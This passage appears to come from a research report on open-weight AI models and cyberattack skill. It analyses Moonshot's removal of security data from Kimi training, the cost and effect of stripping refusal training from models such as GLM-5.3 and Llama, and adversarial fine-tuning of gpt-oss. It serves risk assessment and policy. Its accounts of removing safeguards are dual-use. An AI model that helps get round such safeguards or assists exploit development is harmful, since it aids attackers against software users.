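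None of these weaknesses is specific to security. A model that loses track of a network will probably also lose track of a large program it is repairing, and customers will pay for a model that doesn't. A developer who trains away this weakness to sell a better coding assistant should expect the model to become a better attacker too.

Some attack skills have no close equivalent in ordinary programming. Few programmers need to hide their activity from a security team, or to know which parts of a browser engine's memory are useful to an intruder. A model's developer may be able to leave these skills out, but it is unclear how much difference that would make.

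### A missing length check

Suppose a program receives messages over a network, and each message begins with a number that gives the length of the text that follows. The program sets aside memory for 100 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the space. Its programmer assumed that no message would be longer than 100 characters, and every message from the company's own software fits. A longer message would overwrite whatever lies next in memory.

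The program uses a length supplied by the sender without checking it. To find this problem, a reviewer has to trace the length back to the network, see that nothing compares it with 100, and understand what happens if it is larger. One added line of code fixes the problem by rejecting messages that are too long. A careful reviewer will also write a test that sends an overlong message, to confirm that the old version fails and the new one doesn't.

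An attacker needs the same sentence describing the bug as the person repairing it, and much the same test. Sending an overlong message already reaches the lowest rungs of Lee and Brumley's exploit ladder. The repairer can stop there, but the attacker still has to turn an accidental memory overwrite into a controlled one on a machine with modern defences, which may take weeks or prove impossible.

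Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, but writing an exploit then takes specialised work that repair doesn't. A model could therefore in principle be excellent at repairs and poor at exploits. A model that repairs such flaws well but can't find them is much harder to imagine. A developer who wants to separate attack skill from coding skill thus has a better chance with exploit writing, which most published tests measure, than with finding flaws.

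The example also shows why "security-related data" is hard to define. The programmer who adds the missing check may title the change "fix crash on long input" and never mention security, but a model trained on the change learns to notice missing checks. If a filter keeps such changes, the model retains much of its skill at finding flaws. Removing them all would deprive the model of lessons that any good programmer needs. In the NVIDIA mid-training recipe, proposed changes to programs made up about two fifths of the data.

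### Where developers say the skill came from

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model for its cyber abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* both give this explanation, and the model's scores are consistent with it. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which was 16.6 points more than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved every task on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, at the first attempt.

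Attack skill and coding skill have risen together. Irregular reports that the top Cybench score went from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On the hardest of the firm's private tasks, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. But the shared rise doesn't show that one skill produced the other, because developers also spent more on computation and improved their data in the same period, and either change could have raised both. Irregular attributes the gains to better reasoning, better-chosen training data and better software around the models.

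Anthropic's denial that it trained the model to hack could also be true even if the training data contained a good deal about hacking. The internet holds decades of vulnerability reports, conference talks and solutions to hacking contests, and any large collection of text and code will include some of them.

Moonshot found that its own model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Maier reports that the company traced the rise to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier takes this to mean that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is reasonable for the mid-training data but less convincing for the reinforcement learning, because somebody had to choose or write those tasks, even if they had defence in mind.

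The two accounts support different policies. If attack skill is a by-product of general ability, as Anthropic's account implies, a developer can reduce it only by building a weaker model. Moonshot's account implies that at least part of the skill has a source that a developer can find and remove.

Anthropic tried something similar while training Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after starting Project Glasswing. It "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", as quoted by ITPro, meaning that it tried to lower the model's cyber abilities without affecting its others. Anthropic rated the model's cyber abilities below those of Mythos Preview, and its other abilities clearly improved on those of Opus 4.6. The Decoder describes a big leap in coding and a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents.

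The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview may mean that training separated attack skill from coding skill, but the evidence is weak. Any other difference between the two models could also have produced the gap. It would be more useful to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the effort to reduce its attack skill. Anthropic also added new filters that detect and block dangerous security requests, so it evidently did not want to rely on the training alone.

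### Moonshot's comparison

According to Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website, the further training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro included reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. For the version it meant to publish, Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested this model against a version trained with that data and those tasks included.

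The test was an internal one, built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and the kernel of Linux, the core of that operating system. The software's normal defences were on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the binary, and it had to end up running code of its own on the target. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model managed this within three attempts. Constantin gives Moonshot's scores for both versions, for K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash:

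| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The removal doubled the failures, but the released model still solved four fifths of the tasks. For an attacker with a known flaw to exploit and three attempts, the chance of success would fall from about nine in ten to about eight in ten, which would be a nuisance but would hardly change anyone's plans.

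K3's score is a useful reference point. Without the removal, further training raised it by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale, where few tasks are left to gain or lose. A common remedy is to use the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 0.50 for K3, 9.53 for the version without the removal and 4.26 for the released one. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the gain that the removal cancelled is

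(ln 9.53 − ln 4.26) / (ln 9.53 − ln 0.50) ≈ 0.27.

By either measure, at least 70% of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security data it could identify. What remained must have come from general training or from security material that the filter missed. Moonshot's figures don't show how much came from each, and the earlier example of the missing length check suggests that the two can't be clearly separated anyway.

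The test also appears to have been small. The four scores match 7, 19, 17 and 18 out of 21, which suggests 21 tasks, though 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were 21, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the version without the removal, failing four instead of two. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 71% to 97% for the version without the removal and 60% to 92% for the released model, so chance could easily account for the difference. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 210 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

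The conclusion that most of the skill survived is more certain than the estimate of how much was lost, because even the lower end of the released model's interval is far above K3's score.

Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody else can run it on other models or examine the hints. The hints may supply some of the knowledge that the removal took away, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. Because the model starts from a known flaw, the result is also weak evidence of how well it finds unknown ones.

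The timing of the removal matters too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) refers broadly to the "training corpus", but Maier's more detailed account places the removal in mid-training and reinforcement learning, which both come after pretraining. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot's account gives no sign that the company tried to remove that ability. Removal from the start of pretraining might achieve more, but it would cost far more to test on a model of nearly three trillion parameters, and its effects might not last once people could retrain the model.

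The comparison also covers only attack skill. To show that attack skill can be separated from coding skill, a developer has to lower the first and show that the second didn't change. The released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the removal clearly didn't ruin it as a coding model. But Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne give no coding score for the version without the removal, so the removal may have made the model slightly worse at programming, much worse, or no worse.

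### What outside tests found

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran K3 and the released K3.1 Pro through a wider set of benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives the scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents at the command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 58% | 73% |
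| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security, combined) | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% |

The model's large gains are on tests where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Scores on tests that depend more on knowledge or a single piece of reasoning rose by two to five points. Franzen draws the same distinction and takes the results as evidence of better execution more than better general reasoning. The security scores rose with the execution scores, even though Moonshot had removed security material from two stages of training. This is what one would expect if general practice at long tasks also improves attack skill.

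The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models and the tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Moonshot neither chose nor ran the tests, which is an advantage.

The released model scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's own test but above it on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, 64% to 57%. Both results may be correct, because Moonshot tested only exploit writing, while the index combines several kinds of security task. If so, the removal may have lowered exploit-writing skill more than attack skill in general. The AI Security Institute rated K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which is consistent with that explanation.

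### Kimi K3 as a counterexample

K3 provides the best evidence that attack skill can be separated from coding skill. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it third among the models the company had tested, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The British and American institutes found it much further behind in cyber ability. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

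The difference was larger at the top of the exploit ladder. UK AISI / CAISI report that K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models averaged 20. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times.

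If coding and attack were one skill, a model close to the leaders in one should have been close in the other. The test conditions don't explain the gap. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards, but K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals were not holding it back. The institutes ran only some of their tests on K3, and 41 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. A model that fails all 41 could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%, but that is far below 20 in 41, or 49%.

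A better explanation is that K3 was further behind the frontier in general ability than one would expect from its headline scores. The Decoder points out that K3 also lagged in mathematics, which would be odd if it lacked only security training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that the model's performance was uneven and probably better on benchmarks than in practical use. He put it at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with a median guess of six, and further behind in pretraining than in post-training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be part of the reason.

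K3's score of 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, supports this. Artificial Analysis published the comparison three months after K3's release, so it doesn't show exactly where K3 stood among its rivals in July. It does show that K3 was weak at a demanding kind of coding work, and that part of the apparent gap between its coding and attack skills was due to differences in how hard the tests were.

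Within three months, K3.1 Pro then made up most of the shortfall on Moonshot's own test, raising the score from 33.3% to 81.0% without the security data that Moonshot had identified. If attack and coding skill had been separate in K3, more general training should have widened the gap between them. K3 seems instead to have had too little of the training that improves both.

However, Moonshot's figures can't be compared directly with the institutes'. Both tests required a model to run its own code with the defences on, but K3 managed this for a third of Moonshot's tasks and for none of the flaws in ExploitBench. Either Moonshot's tasks are easier, perhaps because V8 is an unusually hard target, or Moonshot got better performance from its own model than the institutes did. K3.1 Pro's 81% and the American models' 49% therefore don't show that the open model has overtaken them.

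### Missing knowledge or weak persistence

The right policy depends a good deal on whether models like K3 fail because they lack security knowledge or because they can't sustain a long task. A developer may be able to withhold security knowledge without hurting ordinary programmers, but no developer will withhold the ability to sustain long tasks, because customers pay for that in a coding model.

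Irregular's assessment of K3 suggests that persistence is an important part of attack skill. On short, self-contained tasks, K3 solved problems in cryptography, memory corruption and browser exploitation, and adapted publicly known techniques well to new settings. This required a fair amount of security knowledge. K3 was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. An earlier open model, GLM-5.2, had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. On Irregular's hardest suite, which requires original research on real targets, K3 made progress but produced no confirmed result. Irregular keeps its tasks private, so readers have to take its diagnosis of the failures largely on trust.

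A little arithmetic shows how much reliability alone could explain. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model completes each with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It finishes the whole attack with probability

*P* = *p*³².

K3's one success in ten corresponds to a success rate per step, *p*, of about 0.93. A success rate of 65%, midway between those of the two best closed models, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.987. On these assumptions, a model could go from K3's level to the leaders' if its error rate per step fell from about 7% to a little over 1%, even with no new security knowledge.

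The institutes' data show where the assumptions are too simple. With a *p* of 0.93, a model should get through about 12 steps on average before it fails, but K3 got to step 17, so its failures must have come later in the attack than they would if every step were equally likely to fail. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference suggests that some later steps were especially hard for K3, possibly because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

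ExploitBench also gives some support to the knowledge explanation. According to Anthropic, the benchmark divides exploit writing into 16 abilities in five tiers. K3 never reached the top. Near the top, a model has to get past engine-specific defences, and general programming experience doesn't help much with those. But a model reaches the top last, so one that makes mistakes over a long session will fail there more often than at the bottom, whatever it knows. K3's failure to reach the top therefore doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge.

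The two causes are also hard to separate because each can make up for the other. An expert who knows how an engine arranges its memory may need five experiments where a newcomer needs fifty. A model with the newcomer's knowledge might run out of turns after thirty and look as if it lacked persistence. Conversely, a very persistent model can work out the missing facts from the source code, or find them in public documents if it has internet access. If that is right, removing security data will achieve less as models get better at long tasks, because they can recover more of what the developer left out.

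Moonshot's result is consistent with this. The company removed knowledge and added a great deal of practice at long tasks, and the score rose by almost 48 points. Lack of persistence therefore seems to have been a larger obstacle than lack of knowledge between K3 and K3.1 Pro. This may not hold for the hardest exploits, about which neither Moonshot's test nor Irregular's gives much information.

The evidence so far suggests that a developer can lower exploit skill somewhat by removing security data late in training and still have a competitive coding model. That makes release conditions like Moonshot's fairly easy to meet. A strict, fixed ceiling would be harder to meet, because the developer cannot count on this method to bring a model as strong as K3.1 Pro below it. On present evidence, bringing K3.1 Pro's exploit score back to K3's level would also mean giving up much of the general training.

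### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would train four versions of one model from the same starting point, two that keep the security data (K) and two that lose it (L). In each group, one version would get a little general practice at long coding tasks and the other a lot. If *A* is the log-odds of success on an attack test, the effect of the data is *A*(K, little) − *A*(L, little) for the versions with little practice and *A*(K, much) − *A*(L, much) for those with much. If the effect is smaller with more practice, persistence can make up for missing knowledge, and removing the data will become less useful as models improve. If the effect is as large or larger, removing the data could remain useful.

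Each version would also take coding tests, including low-level ones. The skills are separable to the extent that removing the data lowers the attack scores without lowering the coding scores. Moonshot has in effect tested the two versions that had a lot of practice, but reported only their attack scores.

Several controls would make the outcome easier to interpret. A fifth version should keep the security data but lose the same amount of ordinary code, since any model may get worse with less training data. The experimenters should try filters of increasing strictness, from one that removes only explicit material on hacking to one that also removes repairs of memory errors. If coding skill starts to fall at about the same point as attack skill, the two are largely one skill. Each training run should be repeated, because two runs on the same data can give different results. The experimenters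 would also need a few hundred tasks based on flaws disclosed after the training data was collected. Some tasks should include a hint and others should not, so that the test covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

Few organisations could afford this with a model as large as K3. With smaller, cheaper models, experimenters could also filter the pretraining data. But small models may lack the persistence that seems to matter most, so a filter that worked on them might fail on a large one.

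Without training a model, researchers could study why K3.1 Pro fails certain tasks in a controlled test by repeating those tasks with two kinds of help. In some runs, the model would get a short technical briefing on the target. In others, it would get no new facts, but a person would keep a record of its progress and point out when it had lost track of the plan. If the model succeeds more often with the briefings, it lacked knowledge, and if it succeeds more often with the record-keeping, it lacked persistence. Government institutes already run controlled tests of this sort on both open and closed models.

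With even less effort, Moonshot could answer the most practical question for other developers, which is how much removing the security data worsens a model at ordinary programming. It has already trained K3.1 Pro both with and without that data, so it would only need to run the two versions through the coding benchmarks in its launch post and publish the scores side by side.

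## What it costs to remove refusals

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its attack skill when Moonshot left security data out of its later training, so anyone who publishes a strong coding model should assume that it can also attack software. Once the weights are downloaded, the main safeguard is the model's training to refuse. How many people that stops depends on the cost of safeguard removal (any change to the weights that makes a model stop refusing) and on what the altered model can still do.

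### Why refusals are shallow

Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold help but leaves most of its knowledge in place. It happens late in training, uses far less data than pretraining, and rewards the model only for how it responds to certain requests. It doesn't penalise the model for understanding memory errors, and few developers would want it to, because customers rely on that understanding to repair their software.

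Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything about hacking, and only has to reverse a late and comparatively small change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, but that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so protective measures can at most make the work burdensome. Removing the safeguards from present models doesn't take very much work.

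### The price of removal

In 2023, researchers cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1% for less than $200. Others removed a closed commercial model's refusals for a few dollars, using a training service its developer sold to customers.

The best recent figures are for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose refusals Anthropic's researchers removed as part of the study by Fasano and colleagues. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 chip-hours (hours of running one specialised processor), or roughly $4,400 of computing. The researchers estimated that a team with previous experience would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. In a simulated attack scenario, the altered model complied in all 50 attempts.

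The cost of removing refusals has risen since 2023, but so has the size of the models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The 2023 work cost less than $2.90 per billion parameters, and the two estimates for GLM-5.3 are $1.60 and $5.80 per billion. Three years of progress in refusal training have not obviously made removal more expensive for a model of a given size.

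Removal also takes far less compute than training. A pretraining run on only 10,000 chips for four weeks would use 6.7 million chip-hours, about 3,000 times what Anthropic used to remove the refusals. GLM-5.3's training may have used less than that, but the difference would still be very large.

These figures leave out wages. Anthropic employs some of the world's most experienced model trainers, and its first attempt still took almost four times as long as it thinks a practised team would need. A typical criminal couldn't do this work, and hiring someone who could might cost more than the computing. That expense would be a real barrier if every user had to pay it, but most users of an altered model never will, because one capable person can alter a model and pass on copies. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

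Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but any well-equipped laboratory can check Anthropic's estimate by downloading GLM-5.3 and repeating the work. Even if the true cost were many times the estimate, an organised criminal group could still afford to remove the refusals.

### The safety gap study

The most systematic measurements come from older models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested two families of open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards. Meta's Llama-3 models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

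The researchers wanted to know how much accurate help each model would give to someone with a harmful request. They measured knowledge and willingness separately, because a direct test would need a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which they considered too risky to publish. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse received a score. To measure willingness, they wrote openly harmful requests (283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks), and an automated grader judged whether the model complied.

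If *a* is a model's accuracy on the knowledge questions and *c* the share of harmful requests with which it complies, its "effective dangerous capability" is

*E* = *a* × *c*,

and the safety gap is *E* after removal minus *E* before. A model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero, as does a willing model that knows nothing.

Dombrowski and colleagues made several altered versions of most models. The table gives the cyber results for each model's most compliant version, since an attacker could choose that one. The gap is in percentage points.

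| Model | Cyber accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 36% → 36% | 3% → 71% | 24 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 40% → 40% | 3% → 90% | 35 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 46% → 46% | 1% → 98% | 45 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 57% → 58% | 12% → 100% | 51 |
| Llama-3, 405 billion | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 34% → 35% | 73% → 66% | −2 |
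| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 41% → 41% | 58% → 97% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 53% → 53% | 21% → 100% | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 61% → 62% | 21% → 100% | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 63% → 64% | 21% → 99% | 50 |

Accuracy hardly moved in any of these versions, which is direct evidence that the refusals had been hiding knowledge without reducing it. When accuracy stays the same, the gap simplifies to

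gap = *a* × (*c* after − *c* before).

This explains why the gap widened with size. Larger models have more knowledge, so *a* rises, while removing refusals brings compliance close to 100% at almost any size. All but one of the original Llama models complied with at most 5% of cyber requests, so most of the growth in that family's gap comes from knowledge. In the Qwen family, the smallest models rarely refused, so removal changed little, and the gap grew partly because the larger original models refused more often.

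The Llama gap stops growing after 70 billion parameters, but this probably reflects the experiment more than the model. Not every method the researchers used on the other models produced a good version of the largest one, and the best version still refused 13% of cyber requests. If it had complied with all of them, the gap would have been about 59 points.

The multiple-choice format also makes the small models look more capable than they are. Guessing among four options gets 25% right on average, so a score of 36% reflects little knowledge. On the published measure, the Llama cyber gap doubles between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the gap quadruples, from about 10 points to 40.

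The biology and chemistry results show the same pattern at different levels. On biology, the original Llama models' accuracy rose from 57% at the smallest size to 85% at the largest, and the gap grew from 36 points to 65. On chemistry, accuracy rose from 40% to 73% and the gap from 23 points to 59. The computer security questions may have been harder, so these scores don't show that the models were more dangerous in biology than in computer security.

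A developer who tested only the released Llama models would have missed nearly all of their dangerous cyber capability. The released models' effective dangerous capability in cyber stayed at 7% or below at every size, because refusals increased along with knowledge. With refusals removed, it rose from 26% at 1 billion parameters to more than 50% at the two largest sizes.

Further training can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues trained models on harmless material, as a company might when adapting a model to its business. Afterwards, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with more than 70% of the cyber requests, up from 1%. A company may not notice such a change unless it tests for refusals again.

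The measure has weaknesses that matter more for cyberattacks than for the other subjects. Picking the true statement about a password system from four options is much easier than writing an exploit. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and the authors accept that the result will be too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. They studied two model families with fairly light safeguards, so the exact gaps may be different in newer models. The finding that models keep their knowledge after their refusals are removed is better supported, because it held in both families and all three subjects.

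### Whether removal damages the model

Removing a model's refusals may make it less capable. If doing so badly damaged the model's reasoning, attackers would have to choose between the original model, which refuses their requests, and an altered one that complies but makes mistakes.

Some alterations in the FAR.AI study did make the models less capable. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. Several altered versions scored 10 to 30 points below the original. The loss was smaller in larger models, and was 5 to 8 points for the largest Llama model. One altered version of the largest Qwen model scored 54% on cyber knowledge, down from 63%. But the versions that complied most were often among the least damaged. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version that complied with every cyber request scored 98% on the trivia questions, compared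 with 97% for the original. An attacker who compared a few versions could have found one that had lost little capability.

Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3 is similar. Vonk reports no drop on science questions after refusals were removed. This is better evidence than the trivia result because the model is recent and the questions are harder, but neither test covers long tasks, where small losses compound. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, lowering the success rate per step from 98.7% to 97.7% would cut the chance of finishing from about 66% to 47%. A loss of one percentage point would be impossible to detect with 100 trivia questions and hard to detect with most science tests.

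Testers could settle this by running the original and altered versions of one model through the same cyber range, with a scenario that the original doesn't refuse. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a moderate loss of reliability on long attacks remains possible. Such a loss would make an altered model less dangerous than the original's scores suggest, but it would not restore the protection that the refusals gave, because an attacker can retry failed steps and train the altered model further to recover or add skill.

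### What it costs to run a very large model

The stronger objection is that the hardware needed to run these models may protect the public better than their refusals do. People can download Kimi K3, but its 2.8 trillion parameters won't fit on any home computer. Vonk notes that even GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre equipment.

A rough estimate shows how large this barrier is. Suppose that each parameter takes one byte of storage, that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and that companies rent out chips in servers of eight, which hold 640 gigabytes together. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the number of chips is

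8 × ⌈*N* / 640⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of servers. Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 imply a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Rent per day | Rent per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 16 | $768 | $23,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 40 | $1,920 | $57,600 |

Real costs could easily be half or double these estimates. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the number of chips Kimi K3 needs to 24, possibly with some loss of quality. However, small customers may pay more than $2 per chip-hour.

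By this estimate, running GLM-5.3 for six days costs more than Anthropic spent on removing the model's refusals. The ratio is probably similar for Kimi K3. If the cost of removal grows in proportion to size, altering K3 would cost between $4,500 and $16,000, and renting the hardware to run it for a month would cost several times that. The objection that running costs are the bigger obstacle is therefore right for the largest models. An individual with a few hundred dollars can't keep a private copy of Kimi K3 running for long.

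Attackers can rent chips by the hour, so they don't need to pay for a private copy all month. A day with Kimi K3 costs about as much as a good laptop, which a group that breaks into companies for money could afford. Renting carries some risk of discovery because the company that owns the machines has a record of the customer and the payment, but it may not know what the customer is running.

Sharing hardware lowers the cost much further, because one set of machines can serve many people at once. Z.ai's own hosted service charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. McFadyen and colleagues allowed at most 100 million tokens for an attempt at a 32-step range, which would cost between $140 and $440 at those prices, before discounts for text the model has already read. Artificial Analysis paid $1,238.50 to run GLM-5.3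 through its standard benchmarks, slightly more than an experienced team would spend on removing the model's refusals.

Z.ai's service has filters that a criminal would want to avoid, but someone else could run an altered copy of the model and sell access to it. Saxe predicts an underground trade in access to open models, like the trades in malware and stolen passwords. He expects it to remove the technical obstacles for many kinds of attacker. Sellers would charge for the risk and spread their costs over fewer customers, so their prices would probably be well above Z.ai's. Even at ten times Z.ai's prices, a long attack attempt would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

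Smaller models also weaken the barrier. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduced version, turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits. Vonk reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. However, a professional guided the model, and one success doesn't show how often it would succeed.

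Models can also become more skilled without becoming larger. Yicai reports that GLM-5.3 has about as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, which is almost four times as large, scored 32% when the British and American institutes tested it, though the test conditions may have differed, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, an attacker who could afford to run GLM-5.2 in June could run a model much better at writing exploits on the same machines in September.

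Even GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as closed models with similar abilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hardware requirements therefore keep out casual users who insist on running the largest models privately. They do much less to stop people who rent, share or settle for a smaller model, and they become less of a barrier each time a developer builds a more capable model with the same number of parameters.

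### Models with little to remove

When a released model hardly refuses, there is no need to remove its refusals. The smallest Qwen model in the FAR.AI study complied with 73% of cyberattack requests before anyone altered it, and its safety gap was slightly negative. However, the model had too little knowledge for its compliance to matter much.

GLM-5.2 is a more serious case. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model released that February. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 refuses more, but even with its weights unchanged, it complied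 in 64% of attempts in the least effective of Anthropic's three tests, so an attacker might not need to spend the $1,200.

A small safety gap can mean that a model has little dangerous knowledge, or that it already answers dangerous requests without refusing. Readers can tell which only if the developer publishes the model's score after refusals are removed as well as the gap.

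## What further training adds to attack skill

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it can already do, but anyone who has the weights can also train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to consider all the altered versions that others might make. Any gain in capability over the released model depends on what the extra training does.

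### Unlocking, restoring and adding

A model can score higher after further training for three reasons. *Unlocking* brings out ability the model already has, for example by removing its refusals. *Restoring* gives back ability the developer removed or withheld, for example by filtering the training data. *Adding* teaches the model to do something no earlier version could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws part of this distinction by listing undoing a model's safety training separately from training it to perform better at harmful tasks.

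These effects require different amounts of effort and resources from an attacker. Unlocking an ability takes little because it is already in the weights. To restore an ability, the attacker has to find the missing material and train on it. Adding ability has no obvious limit, but it takes data, computers and people who know how to train a large model.

Suppose a released model scores *r* on an attack test and *u* once its refusals are gone. Let *k* be the score of a version that never refused and never lost any data, and *m* the score of the best version an attacker can make. The attacker's total gain is then

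*m* − *r* = (*u* − *r*) + (*k* − *u*) + (*m* − *k*),

where the three brackets measure unlocking, restoring and adding. Developers rarely publish all four scores. The split is also imperfect, because a model might climb from *u* to *k* by learning new methods in place of the ones its developer removed.

OpenAI's researchers point out that a model could gain attack skill as a by-product of training for legitimate security work, so the training doesn't have to look malicious.

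### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated potential harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers instead altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion parameters, as a capable adversary might. They assumed this adversary has technical skill, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model this good from scratch.

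That last assumption is mostly about know-how. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The researchers modified the model in two ways. One rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. The other tried to make it as capable as possible in one dangerous subject, either biology or cybersecurity. The cybersecurity model practised on 264 hacking-contest challenges of high-school, university or unclassified difficulty.

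The researchers kept professional-level contest challenges out of the training and used them for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. They thought a security professional could complete all five ranges and most of the challenges, so poor results would be strong evidence that a model lacked important skills. Good results would not prove that it had reached OpenAI's High level.

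On the professional challenges, the cyber-trained version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the ranges unaided. OpenAI's paper implies that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but its model card states that none did.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used only o3 for comparison. They tested rival open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) only on biology, and did not give them the same extra training. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss would not substantially advance the frontier of open models therefore has direct support only in biology. The company's case on cybersecurity depends on the comparison with o3, which it had judged to be well below High.

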